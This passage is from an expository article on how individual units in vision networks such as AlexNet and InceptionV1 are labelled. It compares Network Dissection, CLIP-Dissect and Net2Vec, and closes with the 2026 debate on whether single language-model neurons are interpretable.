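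In practice, edge filters may not pass the threshold. Olah's team found that Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors dominate the first layer of every vision network they examined. But on MIT CSAIL's page for conv1 of the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, none of the 13 detectors is labelled "lined", "striped" or "banded". Five are labelled "veined", and the best "banded" units fall just short of the threshold.

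The team looked at Network Dissection's labels for mixed3b. Many units they would have called curve, boundary or eye detectors weakly matched some other label, often an object that such an early layer was unlikely to detect. One unit's best match was "cat", but it appeared to respond to whiskers pointing left. These examples suggest that when the label set has no name for a feature, the method can mislabel the unit as well as miss it.

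Human raters may apply a looser standard than the one used in the table. Someone shown fifteen patches of vertical stripes might well accept "striped", even though the unit doesn't respond to horizontal stripes. This could be one reason raters accepted more than half of the Broden labels in AlexNet's second layer, where curves and frequency boundaries would have no exact name. It does less to explain why their acceptance rate was low in conv1.

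### Names chosen after looking

Olah's team both sorted InceptionV1's units and invented the names. Nobody outside the team voted on whether the names fitted, as raters did for AlexNet, so the 80% isn't a share of describable units in the sense used for AlexNet. The team called the families ad hoc and said some were only categories of convenience. They studied a few units in great depth and many for only a few minutes.

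Some of the names, such as "texture" and "low frequency", are also broad enough to cover units with little in common. A sorter who can add a new family whenever one is needed will leave few units unsorted. Broden's list was fixed before anyone looked at the units, so comparing it with a flexible list is bound to make it look worse.

The curve-detector tests answer the part of this objection that says researchers fit names to whatever they find. After naming unit 379 a curve detector, the researchers could predict its response to drawings the network had never processed, and those predictions could have failed. Cammarata also sorted images without seeing the activations, which made it harder to adjust the labels to fit. But the ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors are only 25 of the 1,056 units. The tests show that some early units have precise functions missing from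 Broden's labels, but not how many.

High-low frequency detectors have some independent support. Entezari and Bair (2019) tested AlexNet for blur-selective units, using simple shapes from earlier studies of how macaque brains respond to blur. They found a substantial number, including a group that responds to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. There are also a few candidates in an AlexNet trained on Places, the same kind of network that the raters judged.

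### Curve detectors in newer work

The ten curve detectors in mixed3b do not cover every orientation. Gorton (2024) looked for detectors for the missing orientations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a much larger set, and found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps. Some units that had seemed uninterpretable turned out to contribute to understandable features, so some of the units left over from the hand sorting may have been describable in combination with others.

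*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the search to vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and repeatedly exchange information between them instead of sliding filters across the image. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of three such networks, sorted about 6,600 of the resulting features by hand, and noticed that some resembled the curve detectors of convolutional networks. They plotted tuning curves for those in the second layer of one network and found that each responded to one angle and that together they covered the full range. As with InceptionV1, the researchers named the features after looking at them and then tested the name. Because these features were extracted from many units, they don't show that a transformer has single units for curves.

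## Output units: a test where the correct label is known

Olah's team looked at InceptionV1's units before naming them, so there was no independent answer to check the names against. In the last layer of a classifier, each unit is assigned a class before training, and training pushes its output up on images of that class and down on all others. The "sea lion" unit, for example, should respond to sea lions. If a labelling method gives it another name, the concept list lacks the right word, the probe images lack sea lions, or the scoring rule produced the wrong word.

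Output units are the clearest test of whether the concept list lacks labels for late layers. Comparing the class names with the list gives its exact coverage of these units, whereas the AlexNet rater study gave only a lower limit.

The output units respond to their classes. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, chose 50 output units in each of four ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 50 pictures of each unit's class. They then compared the unit's output on these pictures with its output on ordinary photographs of many classes. On average, the generated picture produced the higher output in 98% or 99% of comparisons. When the generated pictures showed randomly chosen classes instead, the figure was 44% to 49%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

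A class name can still describe an output unit incompletely. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) reports that one network's "carton" unit relies on an earlier unit for boxes and another for Chinese text, presumably because many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry Chinese watermarks.

### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Network Dissection uses labels from Broden, each of which needs images that people have annotated with it. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) lets the words and images be chosen separately by using CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for text. Training made the vectors of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The similarity of two vectors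 therefore indicates how well a word fits an image, even if nobody has annotated that image.

The method first computes $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$ for every probe image $i$ and every word $j$ on the list, where $I_i$ and $T_j$ are CLIP's vectors for the image and the word. It then runs the same images through the network under study and records the unit's activation on each, averaging over positions if the unit produces a map. Finally, it picks the word whose CLIP scores best fit the activations.

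There are many ways to measure that fit. The rule that worked best, called SoftWPMI, gives word $t$ and unit $k$ the score

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 - w_i + w_i\,p(t \mid x_i)\big) - \log p(t)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for the rest. The term $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image $x_i$, out of all the words on the list. The first part of the score is therefore high when the word fits most of the unit's top hundred images. An image that the word doesn't fit at all lowers the score by between 3.5 and 6.2 points, so a few such images can't rule out a word that fits the rest.

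The second part corrects for words that fit many units. To get $p(t)$, the method averages how well the word fits the top images of each unit in the layer. "Animal" may fit the top images of the sea lion unit, but it also fits those of hundreds of other units, so the correction lowers its score more than it lowers the score of "sea lion".

The word list is a text file and the images need no labels, so a researcher can change either one without changing the other.

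### ImageNet: changing the words and the images

Oikarinen and Weng tested the method on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. To give partial credit for labels close to the class name, they used a text network called mpnet to turn each label and class name into vectors, then computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical names. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because they depend on the text network used. Network Dissection scores 0.295 with mpnet and 0.693 with CLIP's text network.

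| Method | Probe images | Words | Similarity to class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.295 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | Broden | 0.420 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 3,000 common words | 0.416 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 10,000 common words | 0.470 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 20,000 common words | 0.526 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet validation | 1,000 class names | 0.975 |
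| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.395 |

Switching from Broden's words to the class names, with the images and scoring rule fixed, raises the similarity from 0.420 to 0.975, and 95% of the units then get exactly the right label. Broden's list is therefore a poor fit for this layer. A list's contents matter more than its length. A list of 3,000 common words does no better than Broden's 1,197, and a list of 20,000 does far worse than the 1,000 class names. Many ImageNet classes have names like "little blue heron", which can't appear on a list of single words.

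With Broden's words, CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Network Dissection (0.420 against 0.295), but the reason is harder to identify because both the images and the scoring changed. The images alone might explain the difference, since replacing Broden's images with ImageNet's raises CLIP-Dissect's score from 0.395 to 0.526 with 20,000 words, a slightly larger gain.

A concept list that contains every class name doesn't guarantee correct labels. With such a list, accuracy fell from 95.0% on ImageNet images to 70.5% on Broden's. When Oikarinen and Weng kept the ImageNet images but replaced SoftWPMI with plain cosine similarity between activations and CLIP scores, accuracy fell to 15.9%. They suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The 95.0% may be slightly inflated, since they had tuned the settings of a simpler version of SoftWPMI on the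 output units of a ResNet-50.

### Places365: was the word missing?

The second test used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Broden contains 267 of the class names, and Network Dissection labelled 43.8% of those units correctly. This gives the following split:

| Outcome with Network Dissection | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 117 | 32% |
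| Wrong label, although the class name is in Broden | 150 | 41% |
| Class name not in Broden | 98 | 27% |

So in a layer where every unit has a known name, Network Dissection failed more often when the right word was available than when it was missing. The 98 is an upper limit on the number of missing words, since Broden may have synonyms for some of them.

Some of the 150 wrong labels may also be synonyms or near misses. Network Dissection's labels had an average similarity of 0.670 to the class names. Even if exact matches account for as much of that average as possible, the other labels must average at least 0.41, compared with 0.295 for all its labels on ImageNet.

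CLIP-Dissect labelled 155 of the 267 units (58.1%) correctly with the same words and images. Only the scoring differed, so Network Dissection's scoring caused at least 38 of its 150 errors. The other errors could come from the scoring or the images.

In a more extreme case, Bykov and colleagues gave Network Dissection all 1,000 ImageNet class names, and it correctly labelled only 19% to 20% of the output units in three classifiers. It got about 95% right on two segmentation networks, which predict a class for every pixel. Those networks had far fewer classes, and they also produce maps that can be compared with the outline of an object. Each output unit in a classifier gives one number for the whole image, so there is no region to compare.

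The activation cut-off may also cause a common label to score higher than the correct one. Suppose that Network Dissection marks an entire image whenever the output is high enough. The top 0.5% of Broden's images is about 317 images, whereas the average scene label has 38. A perfect "attic" unit would mark all 38 attics and 279 other images, for an IoU of 38/317, or 0.12. If 100 of those others were bedrooms, and Broden had 300 bedrooms in total (both figures are invented), "bedroom" would score 100/517, or 0.19.

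IoU can work well on output units with a better cut-off. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how reliably different measures rank correct pairs of unit and label above incorrect ones, mostly on output units. With cut-offs tuned on a small sample of units, IoU scored 0.81 out of 1, not far behind the best measure, correlation, at 0.88. Network Dissection may therefore do poorly on output units largely because it wasn't designed for them, and its scoring could fail less often on convolutional units, which do produce maps.

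The number of class names missing from Broden depends on what the network learned to classify, not on the scoring. Broden has 73% of the Places365 names, but it lacks the ImageNet labels, so Oikarinen and Weng didn't compute exact accuracy for Network Dissection on ImageNet. The AlexNet in the rater study was also trained on scenes, so its conv5 results may make Broden's late-layer coverage look better than it would for a network trained on ImageNet.

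### Missing words and missing images

CLIP-Dissect can assign a label without annotated images of the concept, but Network Dissection can't, because the overlap is always zero. Oikarinen and Weng probed the ImageNet network with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, none of them dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the exact breed for 46 of the 118 dog-breed units and the exact species for 22 of the 59 bird units. Guessing at random among the 118 dog breeds would be right less than 1% of the time.

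In two of these cases, it correctly named the units for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP presumably scores "heron" as a poor match for a dolphin, but a slightly better match than for the images that activate other units. That small difference is enough for SoftWPMI to choose the word, because it compares each word's fit with its average fit across the layer.

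Missing images still lower accuracy a lot. With every class name on the list, accuracy over all 1,000 output units was 46.2% with CIFAR-100 images, less than half the accuracy with ImageNet images. A bad label for a late unit is therefore weak evidence that the list is too short, because the probe images may not contain what the unit detects.

Sometimes the correct label and the images that show it are both missing. Bykov and colleagues label a unit with the concept that its activations best separate from everything else. Their method first labeled the Chinese-text unit that feeds into "carton" as "African chameleon". They then added 50 images with Chinese watermarks, 50 with Latin ones, and a label for each set. The unit's label changed to "Chinese text", and its activations separated those images from the rest almost perfectly.

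### Are hidden units like output units?

The Chinese-text unit is in the layer just before the output, and training did not require it to match a named concept. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden units. They also doubt that every hidden unit has a single correct description, since some respond to several unrelated things and others to graphic patterns with no name.

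Units in the last hidden layer somewhat resemble output units. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng found the unit in that layer that contributed most to the ResNet-50's prediction, then guessed the class whose name was closest to the unit's CLIP-Dissect label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images, about a hundred times the rate expected by chance. Some of these units evidently detect something close to one class, but for most images the label was closest to another class, either because the label was wrong or because the unit does something else.

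A labelling method's success on output units is also a poor predictor of its success one layer earlier. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran the ImageNet test with several labelling methods and added a test for the last hidden layer, where units have no correct labels. For the added test, they generated images from each label and counted how many activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

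| Method | Words | Output units: similarity to class name | Last hidden layer: images that activate the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 0.446 | 57.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.454 | 55.2% |
| WWW (2024) | 3,000 common words | 0.446 | 50.2% |
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.326 | 45.0% |
| FALCON (2023) | image captions | 0.219 | 46.3% |

CLIP-Dissect and WWW tie on output units but are almost 8 points apart in the hidden layer. Network Dissection scores well above FALCON on output units but slightly below it in the hidden layer. Ji and colleagues report about 86% for their method, but that figure isn't comparable because the method discards labels that do badly on this test before taking the average.

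For hidden units, Broden's words did almost as well as the longer list, and in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 they did slightly better (58.3% against 56.9%). This may be because hidden units are less specific than ImageNet classes. Each of the 118 dog-breed outputs needs its own name, but a hidden unit that responds to dogs in general only needs "dog". If hidden units are less specific, the ImageNet test exaggerates how many late hidden units lack a label.

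In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) searched directly for missing labels for units in late hidden layers. For each unit, they started with the five best-scoring ImageNet class names and five random ones. They gave a language model these labels and their scores, and it proposed a new label. An image generator then made five pictures of the new label, and the label's score was the unit's average activation on those pictures. After ten rounds, plus one in which the language model tried to summarise the best labels, a new label scored higher than all the starting ones for 25% of units on average. For one unit, the best label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting".

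That 25% is only a rough estimate of how many units lack a good label among the class names. Any improvement counts, however small, and with five pictures per label, some of the new labels will have scored higher by chance. The search can also miss labels that are far from where it starts. It failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to starting from unrelated class names.

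## Net2Vec: concepts spread across many filters

The tests so far all tried to match each unit to one name from a list. A unit may have no match because the list lacks a word for what it detects. It may also have no match because it encodes only part of a concept on the list and other units encode the rest, in which case a longer list wouldn't help.

*Net2Vec*, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi of the University of Oxford, asks whether one filter is enough to represent a concept, and whether a filter represents only one concept. They had reason to doubt that one filter is enough, because a layer usually has far fewer filters than the network needs concepts, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of filters. For example, the conv5 layer of their AlexNet has 256 filters, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

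### One filter against a weighted sum

Fong and Vedaldi looked for the best filter for each Broden concept, whereas Network Dissection looks for the best label for each unit. They worked mainly with an ImageNet-trained AlexNet whose five convolutional layers have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 filters, so it differs slightly from the version that people rated.

Their main task was segmentation, which means marking the pixels that belong to a concept. It covered 682 concepts, which is everything in Broden except scenes and textures, whose labels apply to whole images. (The other four categories have 861 entries in Broden's table, so the 179 duplicates must all be among them.)

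For the single-filter score, Net2Vec kept Network Dissection's 0.5% cut-off, picked the filter with the highest IoU with the concept on a set of training images, and reported that filter's IoU on held-out images. Its IoU sums include only images that contain the concept, whereas Network Dissection's also include other images with labels in the same category. A sheep filter's score therefore doesn't drop when the filter responds to cows in photographs without sheep, which makes Net2Vec's single-filter scores more lenient.

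The alternative was a weighted sum of all the filters in the layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

At each position of image $x$, the bracketed term is 1 if filter $k$'s activation exceeds its cut-off $T_k$, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ sets how much that filter counts for or against the concept. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of the concept if that value exceeds ½, which happens when the sum is positive. Fong and Vedaldi learned a separate set of weights for each concept by adjusting them step by step to reduce errors on the training images. Using a single filter is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

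Suppose the weights for "sheep" are 1.0 for a filter that responds to animal torsos, 0.6 for one that responds to wool, and −1.5 for one that responds to stone.

| Filters above their cut-off | Sum | Marked as sheep? |
|---|---|---|
| Torso | 1.0 | yes |
| Wool | 0.6 | yes |
| Wool and stone | −0.9 | no |
| None | 0 | no |

The wool filter alone would mark some rough stone walls, and the stone filter corrects this. The torso filter adds freshly shorn sheep. The sum of the three filters detects sheep fairly well, although none of them is a sheep detector by itself.

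The other task was classification, which means deciding only whether an image contains the concept. It covered 1,189 concepts, excluding eight scenes that had no held-out images. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activation over the image without applying a cut-off, then learned a weight for each filter and a constant. They tested on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so random guessing would be right half the time.

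The single-filter comparison is less fair in this task because the filter Fong and Vedaldi chose may not be the one that works best alone. They took the filter with the largest weight in the full combination, whether positive or negative, and relearned its weight. They report in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* that in conv1 the chosen filter did slightly worse than guessing for six of twenty common concepts, including dogs and trains.

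### How often the combination won

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the single filter on held-out images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

*Net2Vec* reports improvements of two to four times from combining filters in the last convolutional layers of networks trained on ImageNet or Places365. Combinations also improved the scores for colours by up to four times, and these gains began in conv1.

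Even the best single filter for a concept often missed it completely. On many photographs of dogs and trains, the best filter for each concept had an IoU of 0, often because no activation in the image passed the cut-off. Conv5 filter 96 was the best filter for trains, but the 26 images that activated it most contained no train. Raters shown its top fifteen images, as in the AlexNet study, would have had good reason to reject "train" as its label.

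In segmentation, a single filter outperformed the combination of filters for 8% of concepts in conv1 and 24% in conv5. Fong and Vedaldi explain this increase by training data and object size, rather than by late filters being more self-sufficient. The combination failed mostly on concepts with 10 to 100 training images, where it overfitted, and on objects that fill less than 1% of an image. A conv5 activation map is a grid of 13 × 13 positions, so such an object covers fewer than two of them. In classification, where object size matters less, there is no such trend. Of the 133 conv5 failures in that task, 103 involved concepts with at most 20 positive training images.

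The high figure for conv1 doesn't show much about how that layer represents what it detects. At most 43 of the 682 segmentation concepts are colours or materials, and the rest are objects and parts. A conv1 filter responds to a patch only 11 pixels wide, so it can't detect a sofa, and it isn't surprising that a combination of edge and colour filters finds sofas slightly better than any single filter. The colour results are more relevant to conv1, but they also have a problem.

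### Why colours gain so much

Part of the gain for colours probably comes from the 0.5% cut-off. The weighted sum can be positive only where at least one filter is above its cut-off, so a combination of $F$ filters marks at most $F \times 0.5\%$ of all positions. As in Network Dissection, a single filter's IoU with an average colour can't exceed about 0.055. Four equally good filters that each mark a different 0.5% could together reach 0.22. This fourfold gain could appear even if each filter followed the colour perfectly and the cut-off hid most of its response.

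The number of filters needed for each category fits this explanation. Fong and Vedaldi combined only the conv5 filters with the largest weights and recorded the number of filters at which the results stopped improving.

| Concepts | Filters at best segmentation | Filters at which classification levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | 8 | later than scenes |
| Parts | 8 | about 50 |
| Objects | 16 | about 50 |
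| Colours | 128 | about 50 |
| Scenes | not tested | about 15 |

In segmentation, colours needed far more filters than any other kind of concept, but this was not true in classification. The cut-off applies only in segmentation, where it lets eight filters mark at most 4% of all positions and 128 filters at most 64%.

The cut-off can't fully explain the advantage of combinations, though, because they also beat single filters at classifying most concepts. Fong and Vedaldi measured how classification accuracy changed with the number of filters in conv3, conv4 and conv5. In each layer, accuracy averaged over all concepts levelled off at about 40 to 50 filters. This is fairly good evidence that concepts are already spread over many filters before the end of the network.

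The numbers in the table aren't exact counts of the filters that encode a concept. Segmentation of materials and parts got worse after eight filters, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to less stable training when there are more weights to learn. Segmentation of "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more filters, while "bottle" and "chair" got worse after the first filter.

They also tested five AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks such as predicting the sound that goes with a video frame or following an object through a video. Combining filters improved the scores of these self-supervised networks by five to six times, compared with two to four times for the networks trained on labelled images. Fong and Vedaldi took this to mean that self-supervised networks spread Broden's concepts over more filters. But the larger ratio could also partly reflect gaps in Broden's labels. Filters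 that detect clear things Broden doesn't name would get low single-filter scores, which would raise the ratio, and a network trained on video might well have some filters like this.

### Filters that are best for many concepts

To see whether a filter serves only one concept, Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each filter was best for. About 15% of conv1 filters were best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were best for at least 30 in classification.

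These high counts don't show that the filters detect many concepts, because every concept has a best filter even if no filter detects it. With 682 concepts and 64 filters in conv1, each filter is best for 10.7 concepts on average. The supplement lists the scores for the ten conv1 filters that were each best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation. Together, they were best for 288 concepts, but even with the lenient scoring, only 22 of the 288 scores exceed 0.04, and some are zero.

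Colour seems to explain many of the higher scores. Filter 37 scores 0.19 for "leaves", 0.06 for "field" and 0.04 for "green", while filter 21 scores 0.22 for "bird feeder", 0.11 for "big top" and 0.10 for "red". These look like ordinary green and red filters, and their other concepts are things that tend to be that colour. The colour itself scores lower than some of these things, as expected if the cut-off lowers the scores of common colours.

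In every layer except conv1 in segmentation, many filters were not the best for any concept. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that these filters don't detect highly distinctive features. Another possibility is that they detect features that Broden doesn't label, such as the curves and frequency boundaries that Olah's team found in InceptionV1.

The supplement has a stricter list of 13 conv5 filters, 5% of the layer, that score above 0.15 for several concepts on both training and held-out images. Some of these filters can look as if they serve several concepts because Broden has several names for nearly the same thing. For example, filter 206 scores well for "aqueduct" and "viaduct", and filter 111 for "screen", "monitor" and "tvmonitor".

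Other filters on the list seem to detect one thing that has no name. Filter 248 scores well for bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths, and swirly and paisley textures. Fong and Vedaldi say it responds to circular, swirly patterns and note that these have no obvious label. Filter 55 scores well for "washer" and "tunnel", perhaps because both have a round, dark opening.

The learned weights also show how concepts share filters, without relying on a single best filter for each concept. Each concept has one weight per filter, and Fong and Vedaldi treated these weights as a vector that describes the concept, hence the name *Net2Vec*. In conv5, the segmentation vector for "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "cat" and 0.73 with "horse", so these concepts use largely the same filters. In classification, the closest concepts to "dog" are "muzzle" and "paw", which makes sense because those parts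 appear in the same photographs. The segmentation similarities may overstate the sharing, since that task didn't require the weights for "dog" to reject cats in other images.

### Filter 66

Conv5 filter 66 is the hardest to classify. It scores 0.21 for "sheep", 0.21 for "horse" and 0.20 for "cow", and it marks the animals' torsos in the best-scoring images.

One interpretation is that filter 66 detects a single thing, the torso of a grazing animal, for which Broden has no label. Broden's "torso" label doesn't fit this filter well because it covers the torsos of different creatures, just as "leg" covers their legs. When Fong and Vedaldi grouped the concepts by their segmentation weights, "torso" was in a group with "person", "arm" and "hand", while sheep, horses and cows were in another group with "ear" and "tail".

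The other interpretation is that the filter partly represents each of three concepts that Broden does name. The layer would then represent "sheep" by combining filter 66 with others that distinguish sheep from cows. A new label might make the filter easier to describe, but the filter still wouldn't fully represent any animal.

The published scores can't settle the question, because the sums for "sheep" include only images with sheep in them. A filter that responds equally to every grazing animal can therefore score well for all three. For example, filter 15's scores for six textures, from "polka-dotted" (0.47) to "studded" (0.20), add up to about 2.0. They couldn't add up to more than 1 if all six came from the same set of images and each image had one texture label.

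Both interpretations can be true, because a filter can detect torsos cleanly while later layers use its output to help recognise sheep. If people would accept a description such as "torso of a grazing animal", the filter is a describable unit without a fitting label, and so a coverage failure, however later layers use it. If people saw nothing in common among the top images of another unlabelled filter, that filter would not be a coverage failure. The missing label alone isn't enough to distinguish these two kinds of filter.

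Net2Vec combines filters, but it still can't discover a concept that Broden omits, because it learns one set of weights for each labelled concept. It can show that the network spreads "sheep" over many filters, but it would never find a curve detector, whether in one filter or in a combination. Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction, because they look for combinations without using labels. The extra curve detectors that Gorton found in InceptionV1 are therefore better evidence than Net2Vec's results for colours that early layers also spread features over several units.

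### What a fitted combination can prove

A fitted combination is much more flexible than a single filter. In conv5, the single-filter method chooses one of 256 filters, while the combination sets 256 weights. Testing on held-out images guards against overfitting, but the fitted weights may still construct a concept that the network itself never represents.

A layer preserves a lot of information about the image, and a fitted sum can extract some of it from filters that have little to do with the concept. An untrained network would have been a useful baseline because its filters have learned nothing, but Fong and Vedaldi tested only trained networks. It is therefore unclear how much of a twofold or fourfold gain any large set of filters would provide.

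*Net2Vec* measures how well a weighted combination of filters can find a concept, which doesn't show that the network uses that information. It learns the weights from Broden's annotations, not from the connections to AlexNet's next layer. ImageNet has no class for "pink", for example, but a weighted sum can still find pink pixels if the filters preserve enough colour. To test whether the network relies on a combination, one could suppress it and check whether predictions for the relevant classes get worse.

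For each segmentation concept, Fong and Vedaldi also compared the filters' individual IoU scores with their learned weights in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. The two were significantly correlated (p < 0.01) for 47% of concepts in conv1, 69% in conv2, 81% in conv3, 79% in conv4 and 82% in conv5. Filters that do well alone therefore tend to count for more in the combination, so knowing the best single filter can be useful even when that filter isn't sufficient.

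The low figure for conv1 is partly due to its smaller number of filters. With conv1's 64 filters, a correlation must be about 0.32 to reach this level of significance, but with conv5's 256 filters, about 0.16 is enough. The 47% figure may therefore understate how meaningful the single-filter scores are in conv1.

### Why rotating a layer removes most detectors

Szegedy and others proposed in 2014 that individual filters have no special status, and that any mixture of them would look just as interpretable. This might seem to follow if most concepts need many filters. Bau and colleagues tested the idea by blending the conv5 units at random.

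At each position in an image, the layer's 256 activations form a vector, $f(x)$. Bau and colleagues made the blends by multiplying this vector by a random rotation matrix $Q$. A rotation preserves distances and angles, and multiplying by the transpose $Q^T$ reverses it exactly. If $g$ denotes the later layers, then $g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$, so a network with the rotated layer can make the same predictions as the original.

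The 80% drop in unique detectors suggests that concepts are not equally likely to lie in any direction. If they were, the rotated units would match different concepts, but about as many of them. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer gradually, the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew. They concluded that training aligns concepts with individual units to an unusual degree, and that this alignment is separate from how much information the layer contains.

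This is compatible with Net2Vec because Bau and colleagues compared single filters with random directions, while Fong and Vedaldi compared them with the best direction they could fit. A filter can be much better than a random direction and still much worse than a fitted one.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a concept corresponds to one direction in a layer with 256 dimensions, and that the closest filter has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction. A combination of filters can in principle match the direction exactly, for a similarity of 1. After a random rotation of the layer, a typical unit has a similarity of around 0.06, and the best of the 256 reaches only about 0.19. The original filter matches the concept only partly, but rotating the layer still makes the best match much worse.

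The rotation doesn't affect how well the full combination can perform in the classification task. If the weights $w$ work for the original average activations $a$, then $Qw$ works equally well for the rotated activations $Qa$, since $(Qw)\cdot(Qa) = w \cdot a$. A fitted combination shows whether the information is anywhere in the layer, whereas Network Dissection measures whether it lines up with single units. Bau and colleagues expected that concepts would often align with combinations of several units, but they set out to measure alignment with single ones.

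Both experiments leave gaps in the evidence about depth. Bau and colleagues rotated only conv5. If colours in conv1 line up less closely with single filters than objects in conv5 do, detector counts would rise with depth even with a perfect list of labels. A rotation test in every layer would help check this.

### The 2026 debate about single neurons

Language model researchers have had a similar argument. Many accepted the superposition hypothesis, that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations, so a single neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture. They therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and similar tools to separate the features.

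In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons were understandable all along. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures come from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata acknowledges that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

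Critics have focused on that last point. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Filter 66 raises the same difficulty, because it detects one concept if "torso of a grazing animal" counts as a concept, but three if only Broden's labels count.

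Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up with a study of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They grouped the situations in which a neuron fires by what the neuron does in the network. Most neurons had one function or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had a mix of functions. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the model's specialised neurons increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

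Each prediction may still depend on many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, applied the same error limit to 23 open models. Within model families, larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word), though these made up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

The result most similar to Net2Vec and the rotation test combined comes from Anthropic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what those neurons add to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the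 fact. The model spreads a fact over many neurons, but people can still understand the neurons individually.

Their focus on output also suggests a way to examine filters like 66. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is the same in both cases, although the texts that activate it might look like an arbitrary mixture on their own. Network Dissection and Net2Vec measure only what activates a filter. If filter 66 turned out to affect the network's predictions in the same way for sheep, horses and cows, that would support the view that it has a single function.

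### How far the language results apply to vision

The language results show that a network can spread a concept over many units while each unit remains understandable, so it is risky to assume that an unlabelled vision unit is an unreadable fragment of a concept. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features.

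However, the percentages from these language-model studies don't transfer to vision networks. The neurons they studied are in a language model's MLP layers and produce one number per token, while a convolutional filter produces a map over an image. AlexNet is also a much smaller and older network, with only 256 filters in conv5. The researchers could describe each neuron in whatever words they liked, so a figure like 90% is closer to the share of describable units than to a count of Broden detectors. None of these studies provides evidence on whether Broden favours late vision layers.

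Cammarata's essay also discusses a unit in the vision network InceptionV1 that was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like a clear example of unrelated concepts in one unit. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the essay's finding that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred units that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Cammarata recommends trying to describe such units without using groups of nouns. Broden's object labels are all nouns, so a unit of this kind would probably score weakly for several of them, much as filter 66 might under Network Dissection's rule.

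Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The units in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than unrelated things. If AlexNet behaves similarly, we would expect a network as small as it is to have a filter for several grazing animals, and labels for individual species would be too narrow for that filter.

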